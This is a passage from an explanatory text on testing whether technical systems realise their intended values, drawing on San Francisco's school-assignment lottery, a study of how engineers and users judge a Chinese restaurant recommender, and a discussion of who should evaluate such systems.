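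Robertson and colleagues say their data do not sufficiently represent low-income, Black and Hispanic families, whose children the system was particularly meant to help. Of the 12 parents who described their background, only one reported a low income, and every household included someone with a degree. The application data cover these families' children but cannot show why the parents ranked schools as they did.

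The city has still not replaced the system, according to the economist Roth's *School choice in San Francisco* (2026). In 2020 the district approved a policy that would have limited choice to zones, but the lottery was still in use in October 2026, when the board voted to replace it with guaranteed places near home. That vote only set a direction, and the final vote is due on 13 April 2027. The new system would start with children who enrol for the 2028–29 school year.

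Roth also reproduces the findings of a November 2026 study by Lo, Ashlagi and colleagues, who had worked with the district since 2019. They used past applications to estimate how families choose schools, then simulated several policies. Zones with reserved seats kept children closer to home and reduced the concentration of minority pupils in high-poverty schools, but offered less choice. Citywide choice with reserved seats and priority by distance could reduce segregation further, but made school assignments harder to predict. No policy was best on every value. Any replacement for the lottery will fall short on something, so the board can learn more from comparing policies than from testing the lottery again.

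### Engineers and users judge a recommender system

An internet company can measure its users' behaviour far more closely than a school district can. *Practitioners Versus Users* tests whether this makes such a company less likely to misjudge how well its system works, using a Chinese platform that recommends restaurants and other local services. The researchers took candidate values from earlier literature, refined them in two focus groups of six or seven people, and interviewed 20 users and 10 practitioners (six algorithm engineers, two product managers and two software architects) in April and May 2021. The study settled on five values: recommendation quality, privacy, transparency, fairness and trustworthiness.

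The practitioners judged accuracy mainly by numerical measures. One was the "area under the curve", the probability that the system ranks a randomly chosen item the user liked above one she did not. A score of 0.9 means the system ranks nine in ten such pairs correctly. New models that did well on past data went to a live trial, where the engineers counted clicks and purchases.

Users had other standards, such as how long it took them to find a good meal. Several did not care whether a restaurant moved up or down a few places, which is what ranking scores measure. One said that a bad suggestion was usually harmless, but that a certain food would make her feel too sick to eat anything. A score that counts every wrong suggestion equally would not reflect this difference. Many were also bored with seeing the same kinds of food. The practitioners knew that novelty mattered but had no good way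 to measure it, so they worked mostly on accuracy.

For transparency, the practitioners had added short reasons to the recommendations, such as "delicious and hygienic for eating". Many users had never noticed the reasons, and others found them uninformative. The platform would still have passed an audit that checked only whether each recommendation came with a reason.

The two groups also had different concerns about fairness. Practitioners worried about whether good but little-known shops got enough exposure and whether all users got equally good information. Users worried that the platform charged loyal customers more or let shops pay for a higher ranking. The study did not establish whether the platform did either, and some users admitted that their suspicions came from other platforms. A denial probably would not convince users, but an independent comparison of the prices shown to new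 and regular customers might.

Thirty interviews about one platform can show what kinds of disagreement exist, but not how common each is. The users interviewed were all between 20 and 40, and the study did not include the shopkeepers, whose income may depend on where the platform lists them. The study also dropped user control and autonomy from its set of values because participants paid them little attention. That is reasonable when studying what people talk about, but it does not justify a platform's never testing for manipulation.

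*Understanding AI Trustworthiness (2025)*, a review of papers from two AI ethics conferences, reports a similar and significant gap between intended, embodied and realised values. Transparency was the most common intended value, with a count of 26, followed by fairness with 19 and accountability with 12. The review cites the example of Ferrario and Loi, who found that explanations may fail to reduce the need for monitoring, or may encourage people to trust a system without good reason. The restaurant platform would therefore have to check whether its explanations help users tell good recommendations from bad ones, as well as whether users notice and like them.

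### What a failed test can mean

A team can see from a failed test that something is wrong, but not what to change. For example, a girl whose parents use the tracking app might tell a tester that it is unfair to her, even though the company promised to be honest with teenagers by notifying them of each location check.

If the notice arrives an hour late, the feature is at fault, and a programmer can fix it without revisiting the choice of values. If it arrives on time but she swipes it away with thirty others, the feature meets its requirement, but the requirement is a poor specification of the value. The company could try a weekly summary or a different sound. If she reads every notice and is miserable because her father checks on her forty times a day, the company has been honest with her, and more honesty will not help. It chose the wrong value or left out another it needed, such as her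 independence.

These faults call for different remedies, and a team will often prefer the diagnosis that requires the least work. It makes sense to look for a broken feature first because that is quick, but a company that has redesigned its notice five times should consider whether notices can solve the problem. Sometimes the design is sound and people use it badly, as when nurses share a login. Training may then be enough, although if nurses on every ward do it, logging in is probably too slow for the work.

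San Francisco's results may have more than one explanation. Robertson and colleagues recommend clearer information about schools, which would address a failure in the system's features. They also suggest that the specification was wrong, because the algorithm was designed to satisfy individual preferences while the district wanted integrated schools and equitable access. On this view, the district should have judged the system by which schools children ended up attending.

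A more radical critic would say that the district should not have relied on choice at all. Robertson and colleagues describe an alternative principle, that a district should give underserved children good schools in their own communities. An assignment algorithm can do little to achieve this because it only distributes existing places. The district now plans to invest in every neighbourhood, starting with the most underserved. Without that investment, guaranteed local places could make matters worse, because about three quarters of the children who received the priority in 2017 enrolled outside the areas with the lowest-scoring schools.

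Participants who had reservations about UrbanSim mentioned missing comment tools, the lack of a common language and poor access for less organised groups. These doubts all concern features or specifications, and none suggests that fairness was the wrong commitment.

### Who should judge

Designers should not be the only judges of their own system. They know what each feature is for, so they may see a purpose where a user sees the word "delicious". They also choose the measurements, and may be tempted to pick ones the system already does well on. But users cannot judge everything either. A resident can say whether UrbanSim's pages seem fair to her, but finding out whether its forecasts are less accurate for poor districts takes data and someone who can analyse it.

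Specialists and the people affected should share the testing. Independent specialists can check the facts, such as forecast errors or the prices that different customers see. The people affected should judge whether they can understand the system and use it to protect what matters to them. Testers need to seek out people who are unlikely to volunteer, because a survey of volunteers may repeat the bias it is meant to detect. Robertson and colleagues recommend making it cheap and easy for families with few resources to take part, and adding safeguards to stop powerful groups from manipulating a system for their own benefit.

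The decision to keep, change or drop a project value belongs to whoever had the authority to adopt it. In San Francisco that is the elected school board, and the role can be uncomfortable. The board recently voted 5–2 for a plan that had less support from parents than an alternative that preserved more choice (Maxwell, 2026, *SF School Board Approves New Neighborhood Enrollment Plan Limiting School Choice*). Before the vote, families had urged the district to slow down, warning that its options did not address inequities in underserved neighbourhoods (Maxwell, 2026, *SFUSD to Replace School Lottery With Neighborhood-Based Enrollment System*).

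The board did not have to choose the more popular plan. Parents who respond to a consultation may be wealthier than those who do not, and the city's commitment to integrated schools also protects children whose parents never reply. But a board that overrules the parents it has consulted should give them a reason they can check. Before the final vote in April, it could publish how much segregation it would accept under the new system, how much it expects results in the weakest schools to rise, and the date on which someone outside the district will measure both.
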